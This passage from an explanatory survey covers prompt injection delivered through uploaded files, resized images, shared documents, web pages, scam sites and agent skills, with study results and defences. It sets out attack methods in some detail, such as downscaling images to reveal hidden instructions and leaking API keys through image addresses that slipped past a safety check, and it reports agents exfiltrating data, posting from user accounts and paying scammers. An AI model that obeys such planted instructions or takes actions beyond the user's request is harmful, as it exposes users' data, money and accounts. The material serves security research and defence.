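A memory that calls a site an "authoritative source" does more than bookmark it, because it records a judgement of quality that the user may never have made. The assistant may then apply that judgement when the user wants a neutral comparison. The recommendation appears weeks later as the assistant's own advice, which makes it harder to recognise as promotion than an advertisement usually is.

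By this test, the prompts in Microsoft's study were attacks, since the companies put them behind summary buttons and friendly share links. They still resembled adware more than data theft, because the companies wanted attention and sales rather than private information. A company could disclose what its button does by labelling it "Summarise this page and save us as a trusted source", though fewer people would probably click it.

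## Files and images that users upload

People often upload a file to an assistant because they don't want to read it. A contract or research paper can contain thousands of words, and an attacker's instructions can fit in one sentence. The user is also less likely to see that sentence in an uploaded file than in pasted text, because a chat box usually shows only the file's name.

### From a file to the model's input

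A PDF file is largely a list of commands that draw characters at certain positions on the page, in a certain font, size and colour. An assistant mainly needs the words, so a program extracts the characters and discards most of the formatting. A reader can't see white letters on a white page or read letters one pixel high, but after extraction both are the same as any other text. A Word file also stores the formatting separately from the words, so a converter can keep the words and drop the colours.

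The application then adds the extracted text to the prompt. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that platforms often do this without clearly separating the file from the user's request. Without that separation, the model may be unable to apply a rule like OpenAI's, which gives instructions in an attachment no authority.

Courts are also concerned about text that software extracts but people don't see. In *prompt injection*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick and Moody quote a warning by Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana. If a judge uses an AI tool to summarise a brief, the tool processes the whole text layer, so one party could give the tool guidance that the judge never sees. Some lawyers then tested this and found that only some models flagged the hidden text. By August 2026, Masnick had reported a real case in which a person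 suing without a lawyer hid instructions in court filings, then hid more after they were discovered.

A photograph or a scanned page has no characters to extract, so the application can run text-recognition software on it or give it to a model that accepts images. Such a model divides the picture into small squares, converts each into numbers, and processes these as image tokens alongside the text tokens. A model that can read a road sign in a photograph can also read an instruction, including one in pale grey on white that most people would miss.

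If a service gives the model only a picture of each page, pure white text on a pure white page does not reach the model, because the picture contains only the page's visible colours. Whether hidden text reaches the model therefore depends on how the service processes the file. Some services extract the text and also give the model a picture of each page, so either kind of hidden text can reach it.

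### One instruction in the middle of a document

Lian and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to hide the text. They put one instruction in the middle of a harmless Word document, without white letters or any other disguise. They chose the middle because readers are less likely to notice a line there and services are less likely to filter it out. They tried no other position, so the results don't show whether the middle works better than the beginning or the end.

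Researchers used the ordinary websites of seven services to upload documents containing instructions, and made a routine request, such as a summary. Each instruction was written to look as if it came from the system, and each had a different aim.

| What the instruction asked for | Services that followed it |
|---|---|
| A false message that the file could not be processed | Grok 3, DeepSeek R1, Kimi |
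| An unrelated sentence about the weather | Grok 3, DeepSeek R1, Kimi |
| A link to another website instead of a summary | Grok 3, DeepSeek R1, Kimi, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| A description of the document as outdated and mostly useless | Grok 3, DeepSeek R1, Kimi, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity |

ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4 followed none of the four. Across all seven services, the instruction succeeded in 15 of 28 combinations.

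The instruction that most services followed, to say that a report is outdated, is also the hardest for a user to notice. A user who asks for a summary and gets a remark about the weather knows that something went wrong, but one who is told that the report is outdated may just not read it, which could benefit a rival of the report's author.

Lian and colleagues do not report how many times they ran each test, and Kimi's answers varied between identical attempts, so repeating the tests could change some of the results. The tests are good evidence that services differed widely, but they cover only the versions available in 2025 and so don't reliably indicate how any service behaves now.

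In another test, the user had mentioned a database password earlier in the conversation, and the uploaded document contained an instruction to find such secrets and add them to a web address. Grok 3 put the password into a link and recommended the link as a source of more complete information. The attacker would receive the password only if the user clicked the link, whereas in Samoilenko's attack the browser loaded an image automatically. The test still shows that an uploaded file can put the rest of the conversation at risk, because the model has access to all of it when it processes the file.

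### Images whose text appears after resizing

Many applications shrink large images before giving them to a model, to save computation or meet a size limit. An attacker can prepare an image that looks harmless at full size but reveals readable text once the application has shrunk it.

Suppose an application shrinks a picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, so that each pixel in the copy stands for 64 in the original. The simplest method, called nearest-neighbour, keeps one pixel out of every 64 and ignores the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can determine everything in the copy by altering only those, about 1.6% of the picture. The altered pixels are scattered among untouched ones, so the full-size picture can look almost normal.

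*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) traces the discovery of this weakness to Xiao and colleagues in 2017, when the targets were computer-vision systems. Attackers then wanted the system to process a completely different picture from the one a person saw. Now that models follow written instructions, the picture the model processes can contain instructions from the attacker.

Most software shrinks images by blending neighbouring pixels instead of picking one. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains how an attacker can exploit bicubic interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones. The method gives some of the 16 more weight than others, and the attacker concentrates the changes on the pixels with the most weight. In the company's example, shrinking the picture turns the background of its large dark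 areas red, and black letters stand out against it.

Trail of Bits tried the attack on the Gemini CLI, a version of Google's assistant that people use by typing commands. The user uploaded an image, and the program displayed no preview of the smaller copy. The text in that copy made the assistant take data from the user's Google Calendar and email it to the attacker through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The researchers had used Zapier's default settings, which approved every action automatically, so the assistant sent the data without asking the user to confirm.

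The researchers also got hidden text to the model in Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's Vertex AI Studio and Genspark, an assistant from another company. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the original picture but sent the model the shrunken one, so a user who checked the picture would not have seen the hidden text. Trail of Bits recommends that services limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or show the user what the model receives.

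The attacker has to know how the target shrinks images, because programs implement the same resizing method differently. Trail of Bits worked this out for each product by submitting test patterns such as checkerboards and circles. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) instead uses an automated program that submits an image, observes the model's response and changes the image accordingly. The program succeeded 84.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for images that stayed fixed.

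Attacks are much less likely to succeed when the attacker can't adapt the image to the target. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 300 images, prepared in advance, on four commercial models. The images had large letters hidden in busy textures such as woven cloth and dense leaves. Shrinking such an image blurs the texture but leaves the letters visible. An attempt counted as successful if the model reported the text in the smaller copy but not at 512 by 512 pixels.

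| Size of the smaller copy, in pixels | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The effect depends on extreme shrinking. Zhao and colleagues shrank images to 64 pixels as a stress test and do not claim that real services shrink them that far. They measured the effect by comparing two answers from a model, so their results don't show whether a person would have spotted the letters in the full-sized image.

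An agent can also read an instruction without obeying it. When the researchers put the images on web pages and sent agents to them, the agent running on Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden text in 67.67% of cases but took a harmful action in only 4%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30.33% and 3.67%. With the baseline images, the two agents took harmful actions in 2.33% and 1.67% of cases, respectively. If each percentage refers to all 300 images, the attack raised the number of harmful actions from 7 to 12 for the first agent and from 5 to 11 for the second, which is a small difference to base conclusions on.

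These results are compatible with Trail of Bits' demonstration. Trail of Bits tailored each image to one product and chose a setup that carried out actions without the user's confirmation, while Zhao and colleagues used one set of images for every model. An attacker who has studied a particular application can apparently do a good deal of harm with a resized image, but someone who posts one image online without targeting an application probably can't.

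In Zhao and colleagues' tests, blurring or compressing the images before the model received them made almost no difference to the attack's success rate. A check called ScaleGuard compares the text a model finds in the full-size image with the text it finds in nine smaller copies. It cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% without rejecting any of 70 clean images. The model has to read every image ten times, and the researchers did not measure the delay.

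### An uploaded document and a shared one

A malicious file is more dangerous when the assistant can also search the user's other files. ChatGPT's Connectors feature links the assistant to services such as Google Drive and SharePoint. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* demonstrates an attack in which a user who uploads one document exposes data from their other files.

The document contained an instruction in white letters one pixel high, after a false end-of-document marker that made the instruction seem to come from outside the file. The user uploaded the file and asked for a summary. The hidden text said that this request was a mistake, followed by a story, in the user's voice, about a developer who urgently needed API keys, the passwords that programs use to access other services. ChatGPT searched the connected Drive, found the keys and put them into the address of an image, which the user's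 browser loaded from a server that the attacker could monitor.

OpenAI had tried to block image addresses of this kind by having ChatGPT's web page check whether an address was safe before displaying the image. The check blocked Zenity's first attempt, but it accepted images stored on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Azure customers can log every request for their files, including any data attached to the address, so the researchers could read the keys in the log. SearchLeak later used Bing in a similar way.

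ChatGPT resisted all four of Lian and colleagues' instructions but followed Zenity's. The two tests may have used different models, but the wording also differed. Lian and colleagues used a single blunt line, whereas Zenity gave a plausible reason for the request and told ChatGPT not to mention the search. Resistance to blunt instructions is therefore weak evidence that a service will resist carefully written ones.

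Accounts of AgentFlayer differ on whether the user has to do anything. Zenity calls it a "0-click" attack, but in its demonstration the user uploads the file, and "0-click" means that no further click is needed. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that someone only had to share the document with the victim. It would then stay in the victim's Drive until a harmless request, such as one to summarise a meeting, led ChatGPT to open it. *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database dated 6 August 2025, also describes an attack without user interaction.

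A malicious document could plausibly reach ChatGPT through a user's upload or through a file that an attacker shares and ChatGPT retrieves, but these are different kinds of attack. An upload is a user-driven injection, in which the user has chosen the document and could have checked where it came from. Retrieval of a shared file is an indirect injection, and the user may never learn that the document exists. The attacker has less control in that case, because the document works only if ChatGPT happens to open it while answering a question, whereas an uploaded file goes to the model at once.

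Zenity adds that a dishonest employee could put hidden text into many of a company's internal documents. Colleagues would have good reason to trust those files, and some would eventually upload one.

OpenAI quickly fixed the specific weakness, according to The Decoder. The attack could extract only small amounts of data, not whole documents, but an API key is short and can be worth more than a long report.

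### Hidden phrases in conference papers

Demonstrations show that instructions in hidden text can work, but they do not show whether people outside a laboratory will deliver them to a model. The largest documented case of people doing so comes from a scientific conference, where the organisers hid the instructions.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) relies on researchers to review one another's papers. For its 2026 meeting, it had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A banned their use. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and to polish a review. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

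*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, hidden from human readers, telling a language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and copied its review into the conference's system, the two phrases would reveal that the reviewer had used a model.

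The number of possible pairs is

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 = 14,449,915,000,

or about 14.4 billion. The chance of drawing any particular pair was therefore less than one in ten billion.

The chance that a human reviewer matches a paper's pair by accident is somewhat higher, because a review contains many phrases. A review with k phrases from the dictionary contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs. If k is ten, a figure invented for illustration, there are 45 pairs, and the chance that the organisers drew one of them for that paper is about 1 in 320 million. The chance stays tiny for any realistic k. Because the organisers drew the phrases at random, the calculation does not depend on the reviewer's style. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. A person also checked every match, in case a reviewer had merely mentioned the hidden instruction.

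The organisers found 795 reviews with both phrases, about 1% of all reviews, written by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. Fifty-one of these reviewers had used a model for more than half of their reviews. ICML removed the 795 reviews. Each submission had a designated "reciprocal reviewer", and ICML also rejected the 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, whose reciprocal reviewer had broken the rule. These papers correspond to 398 reviewers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. The organisers had first linked all 506 to the rejected papers, and corrected this on 26 March.

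These reviewers delivered an instruction without knowing it was there, but they had also broken a rule they had accepted in advance, unlike someone who asks for a summary of a web page. Every submitted PDF contained an instruction, so a Policy B reviewer who uploaded a paper to understand it would have delivered one without breaking any rule. Those reviewers are more like ordinary users, but the organisers give no figures for them.

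In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the rate depended partly on how a model extracted the PDF's contents, which is consistent with the difference between reading a text layer and reading a picture of the page.

The 795 reviews can't be turned into a similar rate for real use. Let N be the number of Policy A reviews that a model wrote from an uploaded PDF, s the share of these in which the model followed the instruction, and r the share of those in which the reviewer left both phrases in place. Then

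795 = N × s × r.

With s at 0.8, N was about 994 if every reviewer copied the model's text unchanged, or about 1,990 if half of them changed or deleted one of the phrases. Nobody knows r or N. The method had also been public knowledge for almost the entire review period, so a reviewer who had heard of it could remove the instruction or work around it. The organisers think they may have caught only the most careless cases.

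Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* mentions that 21% of reviews at a 2025 AI conference were likely AI-generated. That conference had its own rules and the detection method was different, so the figure can't be applied to ICML, but it supports the suspicion that many uses of a model at ICML went unnoticed.

The case is still strong evidence that users can pass an instruction to a model without noticing anything wrong. Hundreds of reviewers did so and submitted the result, even though they were machine-learning researchers, who know more about language models than most users do. The case is weaker evidence about what an attacker could achieve, because including two phrases is a small request that fits the task of writing a review. A model that complies with it might refuse to search someone's mailbox.

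### Authors who ask for praise

Some authors had already hidden text in their papers for their own benefit. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that journalists from Nikkei Asia found hidden requests for a favourable assessment in 17 preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* counts 18 such papers in July 2025. Their hidden prompts range from a plain request for praise to a detailed framework for the evaluation.

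According to *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, many of the authors seem to have copied the same prompt from one another. One researcher decided the practice was wrong and withdrew his paper. Another defended it as protection against "lazy reviewers" who should not be using AI.

*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) gives an example of the frustration behind that defence. An author believed that a model had written one of the reviews of their rejected paper. The other two reviewers had leaned towards acceptance, the reviewer in question did not respond to follow-up questions, and the editors did not assign a replacement. The author was among those who then began hiding prompts in their papers.

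*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* rejects the defence that the hidden instructions were traps for lazy reviewers, because they consistently served the authors' own interests. An author who only wanted to expose a reviewer could have asked for an unusual word instead of praise, and then reported it to the editor. ICML's phrases, by contrast, marked a review without changing its verdict.

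The practice has since reached journals. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that the publisher of *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* retracted a paper that contained a hidden prompt. Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for misconduct in scientific papers, searched the PDF of a preprint for the word "Ignore" and found another prompt, in tiny letters that exactly matched the colour of a graph. The journal version does not contain the text.

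Brown's search worked because the prompt used a familiar opening and remained in the text layer. An author can evade such a search by changing the visible text instead. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) describes a method that rewords a paper's abstract to raise an AI reviewer's scores, without changing the science or hiding anything. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half of the time when the original AI review had recommended rejection. It raised scores by an average of 1.31 points out of ten with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. Rewriting the abstract of a ten-page paper took about five minutes and cost about a dollar.

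A reviewer who uploads a paper with a reworded abstract gives the model text that someone designed to influence it. This is not prompt injection, because the abstract contains no instruction, and a search for hidden words will not find the rewording. Rewording is also hard to distinguish from ordinary editing, so it is unclear what a conference could forbid.

### Traps for reviewers and students

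NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in papers for its December 2026 meeting. Its rules on reviewers' use of models were stricter than ICML's in some respects. For the main track, NeurIPS (2026) planned an experiment that let reviewers use a model provided by the conference on certain papers, and prohibited all other use. Reviewers in the datasets track could not use models at all (NeurIPS, 2026).

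The conference also strictly prohibits authors from using prompt injections to influence a review. It warns reviewers of a "gray zone" in which authors may adjust their wording so that a model will judge the paper favourably, as in Gal's study.

Several reviewers discovered the organisers' prompts and objected in public. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, found the hidden text when he converted a paper from PDF to Word. He assumed that the paper's authors had put it there and rejected the paper. He reversed his decision only after finding similar text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it online.

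Auer fears that other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason. This is the most concrete objection to the method, because such rejections harm authors who have done nothing wrong. The organisers said they were telling any reviewer who reported a prompt not to penalise the paper. That helps only if the reviewer reports the prompt before deciding, and announcing the prompts to everyone in advance makes them easier to avoid.

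He also objects in principle that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's version of her own paper. She thinks hidden prompts may catch some bad reviews without solving the larger problems of peer review.

Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort and shared its method with NeurIPS, defends the approach as workable. He reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of colleagues copying AI-generated reviews. ICML's organisers add that trust also requires people to keep rules they have agreed to. NeurIPS must also protect confidentiality, since a reviewer who uploads an unpublished paper to a chatbot gives it to an outside company.

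ICML's case is strong because its reviewers had accepted a clear ban and its random phrases made a false accusation very unlikely. The evidence at NeurIPS is harder to judge. The phrases The Transmitter quotes include "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer might easily write, and Atito saw the same prompt each time. If the conference relied on a few common phrases, a match would be much weaker evidence than at ICML. The organisers declined to discuss the details because this would make the prompts less effective.

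The method also depends on assistants following instructions in uploaded files, a weakness that model developers are trying to remove. Fixing it would make users safer, but conferences could no longer detect assistant use this way.

Some teachers set similar traps, like the instructor's white text in Watson and colleagues' example. If a student's essay contains the odd detail specified in the white text, the teacher has something more definite than a suspicion about the student's style.

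The objections are stronger in a classroom. ICML's reviewers had agreed not to use models, whereas a student may have permission to use one to understand the question or plan an answer. A blind student's screen reader may read the white text aloud as part of the assignment, and a student who copies the assignment into a plain-text program will see the instruction in black. Either student might follow it in good faith. The odd detail shows that the hidden instruction influenced the essay, but the teacher would have to ask the student how.

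## Pages, offers and add-ons that users hand to an agent

When a user hands a malicious item to an agent instead of a chatbot, the agent may pay for something or run a program before the user sees any result.

Users may hand an agent a web page that contains instructions addressed to the model. They may also hand it a scam page, which presents the same false offer to an agent as to a person and contains no such instructions. Or they may install an add-on, which is a plugin or set of instructions that gives the agent a new ability.

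### When the user is the carrier

A user who pastes a paragraph into a chat has delivered it. The user's role is less clear with an agent, which may open many pages during one task. The user is the carrier if they chose the item and gave it to the agent. If the agent found the item on its own, the attack is an ordinary indirect injection.

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a fake shop that imitated the supermarket chain ALDI and appeared at the top of Google's sponsored results. A shopper who clicked the advertisement and told an agent to buy the television on the page would be a carrier of the attack, but there would be no carrier if the agent searched for a television and opened the advertisement itself.

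In some cases, it is less clear whether the user delivered the attack. A user may choose a legitimate page without knowing that a stranger has left a malicious comment at the bottom. The user has still handed over the whole page, much as ICML's reviewers handed over PDFs containing a sentence they had not seen. With add-ons, the answer depends on whether the user or the agent installed them, because some agents can install add-ons without being told to.

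Agents may leak account details more often when the user gives them a phishing link than when they come across one during another task. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on phishing pages for 15 invented services, including banks and health services. The pages had warning signs such as a misspelled domain. In one setting, the user gave the agent a link and asked it to log in. In another, the user only asked it to sort an inbox that contained a phishing email. All seven models tested sent account details to the wrong place in both settings, but every one did so less often with the inbox.

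One explanation is that a link seems more trustworthy when it comes from the user, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the user who supplied a link also asked for a login and the user with the inbox didn't. The models also left more genuine login requests unfinished when working from the inbox, so part of their apparent caution was a tendency to do less.

### Pages that offer to help with the task

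A web agent repeatedly sends the model the user's original request and the content of the current page, then carries out the action the model returns. That content includes any comments and advertisements on the page.

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes task-aligned injection, in which the attacker presents a malicious action as a way to do the user's task better. This is subtler than ordering the model to drop the task, which developers train models to recognise. If the user asks for a summary of a page, for example, a comment there might claim that the page is out of date and that a fuller version is available elsewhere. The model is already working out how to produce a good summary, and it may adopt the attacker's suggestion as one of the steps. A broad request makes this easier because it leaves the choice of steps to the agent.

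To test the method, the researchers built a travel website, posted comments and images on it as an attacker would, and asked agents to do ordinary things such as summarise the page. They used four agents and nine types of payload. The damage depended heavily on what each agent could access:

- **Do Browser** runs inside the user's own browser, where the user is logged in to other sites. It joined the attacker's video meeting with the camera and microphone on, reasoning that this would give it a better summary. In other tests it sent the attacker a Facebook password that the browser had filled in, and posted a false confession of theft on Twitter.
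- **Browser Use** opens a fresh browser on the user's computer. It copied a system file from the computer to the attacker's server.
- **OpenOperator** runs on a remote machine without access to the user's accounts or files. It reloaded the page until it crashed.
- **OpenAI's Operator** also ran remotely but could keep some logins. It left the travel site for the BBC's website, and in another test it summarised information about New York instead of the page.

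Shapira and colleagues report success rates of 80% to 100% for Browser Use, which they ran with several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They made 20 attempts for each combination of payload and model, and sometimes reworded the more complex injections for a particular model. With only 20 attempts, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. The results show that the method worked well on Browser Use with the models of the time, but they don't give a comparable rate for Operator.

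Operator was harder to attack because it usually asked the user before submitting anything. It gave fewer warnings when the injected text recommended an action than when it commanded one, which suggests that its safeguards relied partly on spotting commands. The user's own wording could also unintentionally make Operator less likely to ask. In one test, the user asked Operator to handle the summary "end-to-end" while they went for coffee, and Operator posted an embarrassing comment from the user's account without asking. The researchers found it much harder to get this result without that phrase.

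### A false notice inside a summary

A page can also harm a user whose assistant only summarises it. In May 2026, *ChatGPhish*, by the security company Permiso, described an attack on people who use a Firefox browser menu to have ChatGPT summarise the page they are reading. Permiso added text to a page on the code-sharing site GitHub, presenting it as a required format for any summary. ChatGPT summarised the page correctly, then added a notice that a new device had been connected to the user's account, with a link to the attacker's site.

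The user had chosen the page and asked for the summary, so the notice appeared in a reply they were expecting. Nothing in the reply indicated that the notice came from the page. The same text would have been easier to dismiss on the page itself, since a GitHub page wouldn't normally contain information about a reader's ChatGPT account.

In another version, the notice contained a QR code. The user would scan it with a phone, bypassing any link-checking protection on the computer. Permiso got the same results with its own web page about Kosovo, so the weakness is not specific to GitHub. Permiso does not blame Firefox, which only passed the page to ChatGPT.

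ChatGPT's website loaded the images automatically, as it had in Samoilenko's attack three years earlier. In Permiso's demonstration, the attacker learned only the user's internet address, the type of browser and when the summary appeared, whereas Samoilenko had extracted parts of the conversation. The attacker could get a password only if the user followed the link and entered it.

OpenAI could not reproduce the first report, which Permiso submitted on 29 April. It classified a more detailed version first as not applicable, then as a duplicate of an earlier report, which suggests that someone else had already found the problem. Permiso published its findings on 29 May without mentioning a fix. The findings show that the attack worked, but they include no success rate.

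### Offers that are simply false

A scam page may contain no text written for a model. Like many legitimate pages, it requests a deposit or an identity number, and the agent provides it because doing so seems necessary to finish the task. This is fraud rather than prompt injection, but in both cases the user gives the agent the malicious content.

A filter for injected instructions looks for text that tries to direct the model, such as an order to ignore the user or a claim to be a system message. A false statement about a product may contain no such text. Suppose two rental sites have identical pages that ask for the same deposit, but only one of them has a car to rent. A filter that examines only the page must pass both or block both. To tell the sites apart, someone would have to look up who owns them or ask previous customers.

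*LoginTrap* (2026) distinguishes instructions in a page's text or images from manipulation through deceptive design and social engineering. A page can use both, for example by following a false security warning with an instruction to the model, but removing the instruction would leave the warning.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, studied this kind of deception in five open-source web agents running on GPT-4o: Browser Use, Skyvern-AI, Agent-E, SeeAct and LiteWebAgent. The researchers built pages that were each designed to get the agent to do one of four things. The pages covered five situations, including online shopping and job applications, and used pressures common in scams aimed at people, such as a deadline, a prize or a message from a supposed authority.

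| Attacker's objective | Example | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Permission abuse | Allowing location tracking while collecting job postings | 80.9% |
| Disclosure of personal details | Giving a home address while browsing reviews | 72.0% |
| Malicious download | Downloading an unverified package to get a product's instructions | 69.9% |
| Disclosure of sensitive details | Giving a bank card number to join a website | 56.4% |

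Across 500 tasks, the average attack success rate was 67.5%. The agents resisted most often when a page asked for sensitive details, and about 72% of all failed attacks ended in an explicit refusal. Their safeguards seem to respond more to obviously private data than to a button that grants access. The average gives equal weight to harms of very different sizes, such as consenting to location tracking and giving away a card number.

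Persuasion explains only part of the result. The agents' readiness to complete whatever a form asked for was also a large part of the problem. In a separate test, the agents had to register for a course, and the form ended with a risky request that conflicted with the user's own. They complied 55% of the time when the researchers added no pressure, and 78.4% of the time when the page presented the request as a necessary step in registering.

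The researchers also tested copies of pages from 26 real websites. The attack's success rate was about 12% lower there, mainly because the agents got lost or crashed on the more complicated pages. Among attempts that ended in either success or refusal, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

The paper's proposed defence, Supervisor, is a program that checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. One check compares the page with what the user has told the agent, such as an employer's correct address. The other works out from the user's request which actions and kinds of personal data the task requires, and blocks anything else. Supervisor reduced successful attacks by 78.1% on average, which would bring the overall rate from 67.5% to about 15%. With Supervisor, agents took 7.7% longer, and their completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 81.7% to 79.0%.

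Supervisor performed better than four other lightweight defences, two of which only added warnings to a prompt. But to check a page's claims, it needs something to compare them with. In the paper's main example, the user had told the agent in advance that the job application required no sensitive information, so a pop-up asking for an identity number contradicted what the user had said. Few people give an agent such information. Supervisor also failed when the request was vague. If a user said only "complete the form", it sometimes treated personal data as permitted and let a malicious field through.

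### Recognising a scam and paying anyway

*When Bots Take the Bait* used a model from 2024 and tested no commercial agents. *ScamWorld*, from November 2026, used newer models and more realistic sites. Wu, Liu and colleagues rebuilt 363 scam sites from reports by victims and authorities, in 26 languages, and added 53 legitimate sites for comparison. The agent started on the site with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental. This could represent a user supplying the link or the agent finding the site itself.

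The agents took the final step the scam required, such as making a payment or giving information, in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the highest. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash fell between them. The agents were more likely to pay than to hand over passwords or access to a cryptocurrency wallet, which resembles the earlier finding that agents protect sensitive details best.

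When the researchers replaced the request with a direct question about whether the site was legitimate, the same models identified 88% to 100% of the scams. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised 98% when asked but still fell for 35% during a task. The models could therefore recognise most of the scams but failed to apply that ability while carrying out a request.

In one case, an agent sent a $150 deposit to a private individual although the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rental. Some agents mentioned a suspicious condition and went ahead, at times treating the user's request as permission to accept whatever terms the site added. The user's choice of page then becomes dangerous, because a request to book a rental can lead the agent to accept terms the user never saw.

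A one-sentence warning made the agents harder to deceive but less likely to finish tasks on legitimate sites. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar drawback with most defences. An exception was giving the agent a list of genuine domains with explicit instructions to check them. When the user supplied the link, this reduced both leaks and unfinished tasks for most models. This fits the example of the two rental sites, because the list gives the agent information that the page cannot provide.

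The scams in *ScamWorld* are probably easier to detect than real ones. Every site displayed a sign of the fraud before the final step, and the researchers had to add that sign to about half of the sites. Many real victims learn that a shop is fake only when nothing arrives, so an agent may have no sign to notice before it pays.

### Add-ons made of instructions

A skill is an add-on that consists of a folder of written instructions and sometimes small programs. A skill might explain how to make presentations, for example. The application puts the skill's name and a short description in the system prompt, and the agent opens the full instructions when a task requires them. People can write their own skills, but they often install ones published by strangers.

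Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-INJECT* that users rarely examine skills in depth and may lack the expertise to do so. An attacker therefore has little need to hide a malicious line in a skill. The usual defence of separating instructions from data doesn't help either, because a skill consists of instructions that the user installed for the model to follow. The model has to judge which of those instructions serve the user.

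Whether an instruction in a skill is malicious can depend on facts outside the skill. One of the researchers' examples is a presentation skill with a line telling the agent to copy every edited file to a central server as a backup. This is useful if the server belongs to the user's employer, but if it belongs to an attacker, the line lets the attacker steal every presentation the user makes.

Schmotz and colleagues put such ambiguous instructions, and others that no agent should ever follow, into 23 skills, creating 202 combinations of attack and task. In tests without a security policy, agents followed the ambiguous instructions in 41% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 79% with Gemini 3 Flash, and most of the other models exceeded 50%. Some of these cases are hard to count as failures, because the agent had no indication that the server was untrusted. The researchers therefore repeated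 the tests with a rule that explicitly prohibited the action, which generally reduced the rates but did not bring them to zero.

The clearly harmful instructions included deleting the user's files and encrypting them to lock the user out. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 8.5% of these instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 15.9%, GPT-5.2 18.3% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 68.3%. Attackers do better when they can try several positions in the file. On a smaller set of attacks, GPT-5.2 carried out 38.9% in at least one of five positions. Scripts were more effective than written instructions, partly because agents often ran them without reading them first. Ambiguous attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time as scripts and 53.8% as text.

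Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker could add a sentence to the skill's description. The description is in the system prompt, so a stranger's sentence there may appear to have more authority than the same sentence pasted into a chat.

### OpenClaw and the non-technical user

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. It can read and change files, run commands, and install add-ons from a store called ClawHub, sometimes automatically. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes seven risks: excessive access to the computer, malicious plugins, prompt injection, mistakes by the agent, leaked passwords and keys, runaway costs, and hasty software updates.

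Most of these risks exist without a carrier, but plugins usually depend on one. Permiso, which also studied OpenClaw, reports that an agent it sent to look for threats found, within minutes, a program that posed as a weather app and stole login details. Earlier versions of OpenClaw also had a software flaw that could give an attacker control of the whole agent when someone clicked a malicious link, without the attacker having to deceive the model.

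For plugins, Zheng and colleagues advise people to use only the official store, install a scanner called Skill Vetter, and reject any plugin that requests access it doesn't need, such as camera access for a timer. The last check is useful because it requires no technical knowledge, but it would not catch the backup line in the presentation skill, since a program that edits files needs access to them.

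The guide advises users to rely on a scanner, but a study it cites casts doubt on that advice. The study used three scanners on 67,453 submissions to ClawHub. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, more than 80% passed the other two, and all three flagged only 0.69%. The scanners look for different things, and some of the flags may be false alarms, so users can't conclude much from a pass or a single flag. *SkillSecurer* (2026) cites a benchmark on which scanners that search for fixed patterns found only 21% to 35% of prompt-injection and agent-control attacks, while detectors based on language models found up to 98%.

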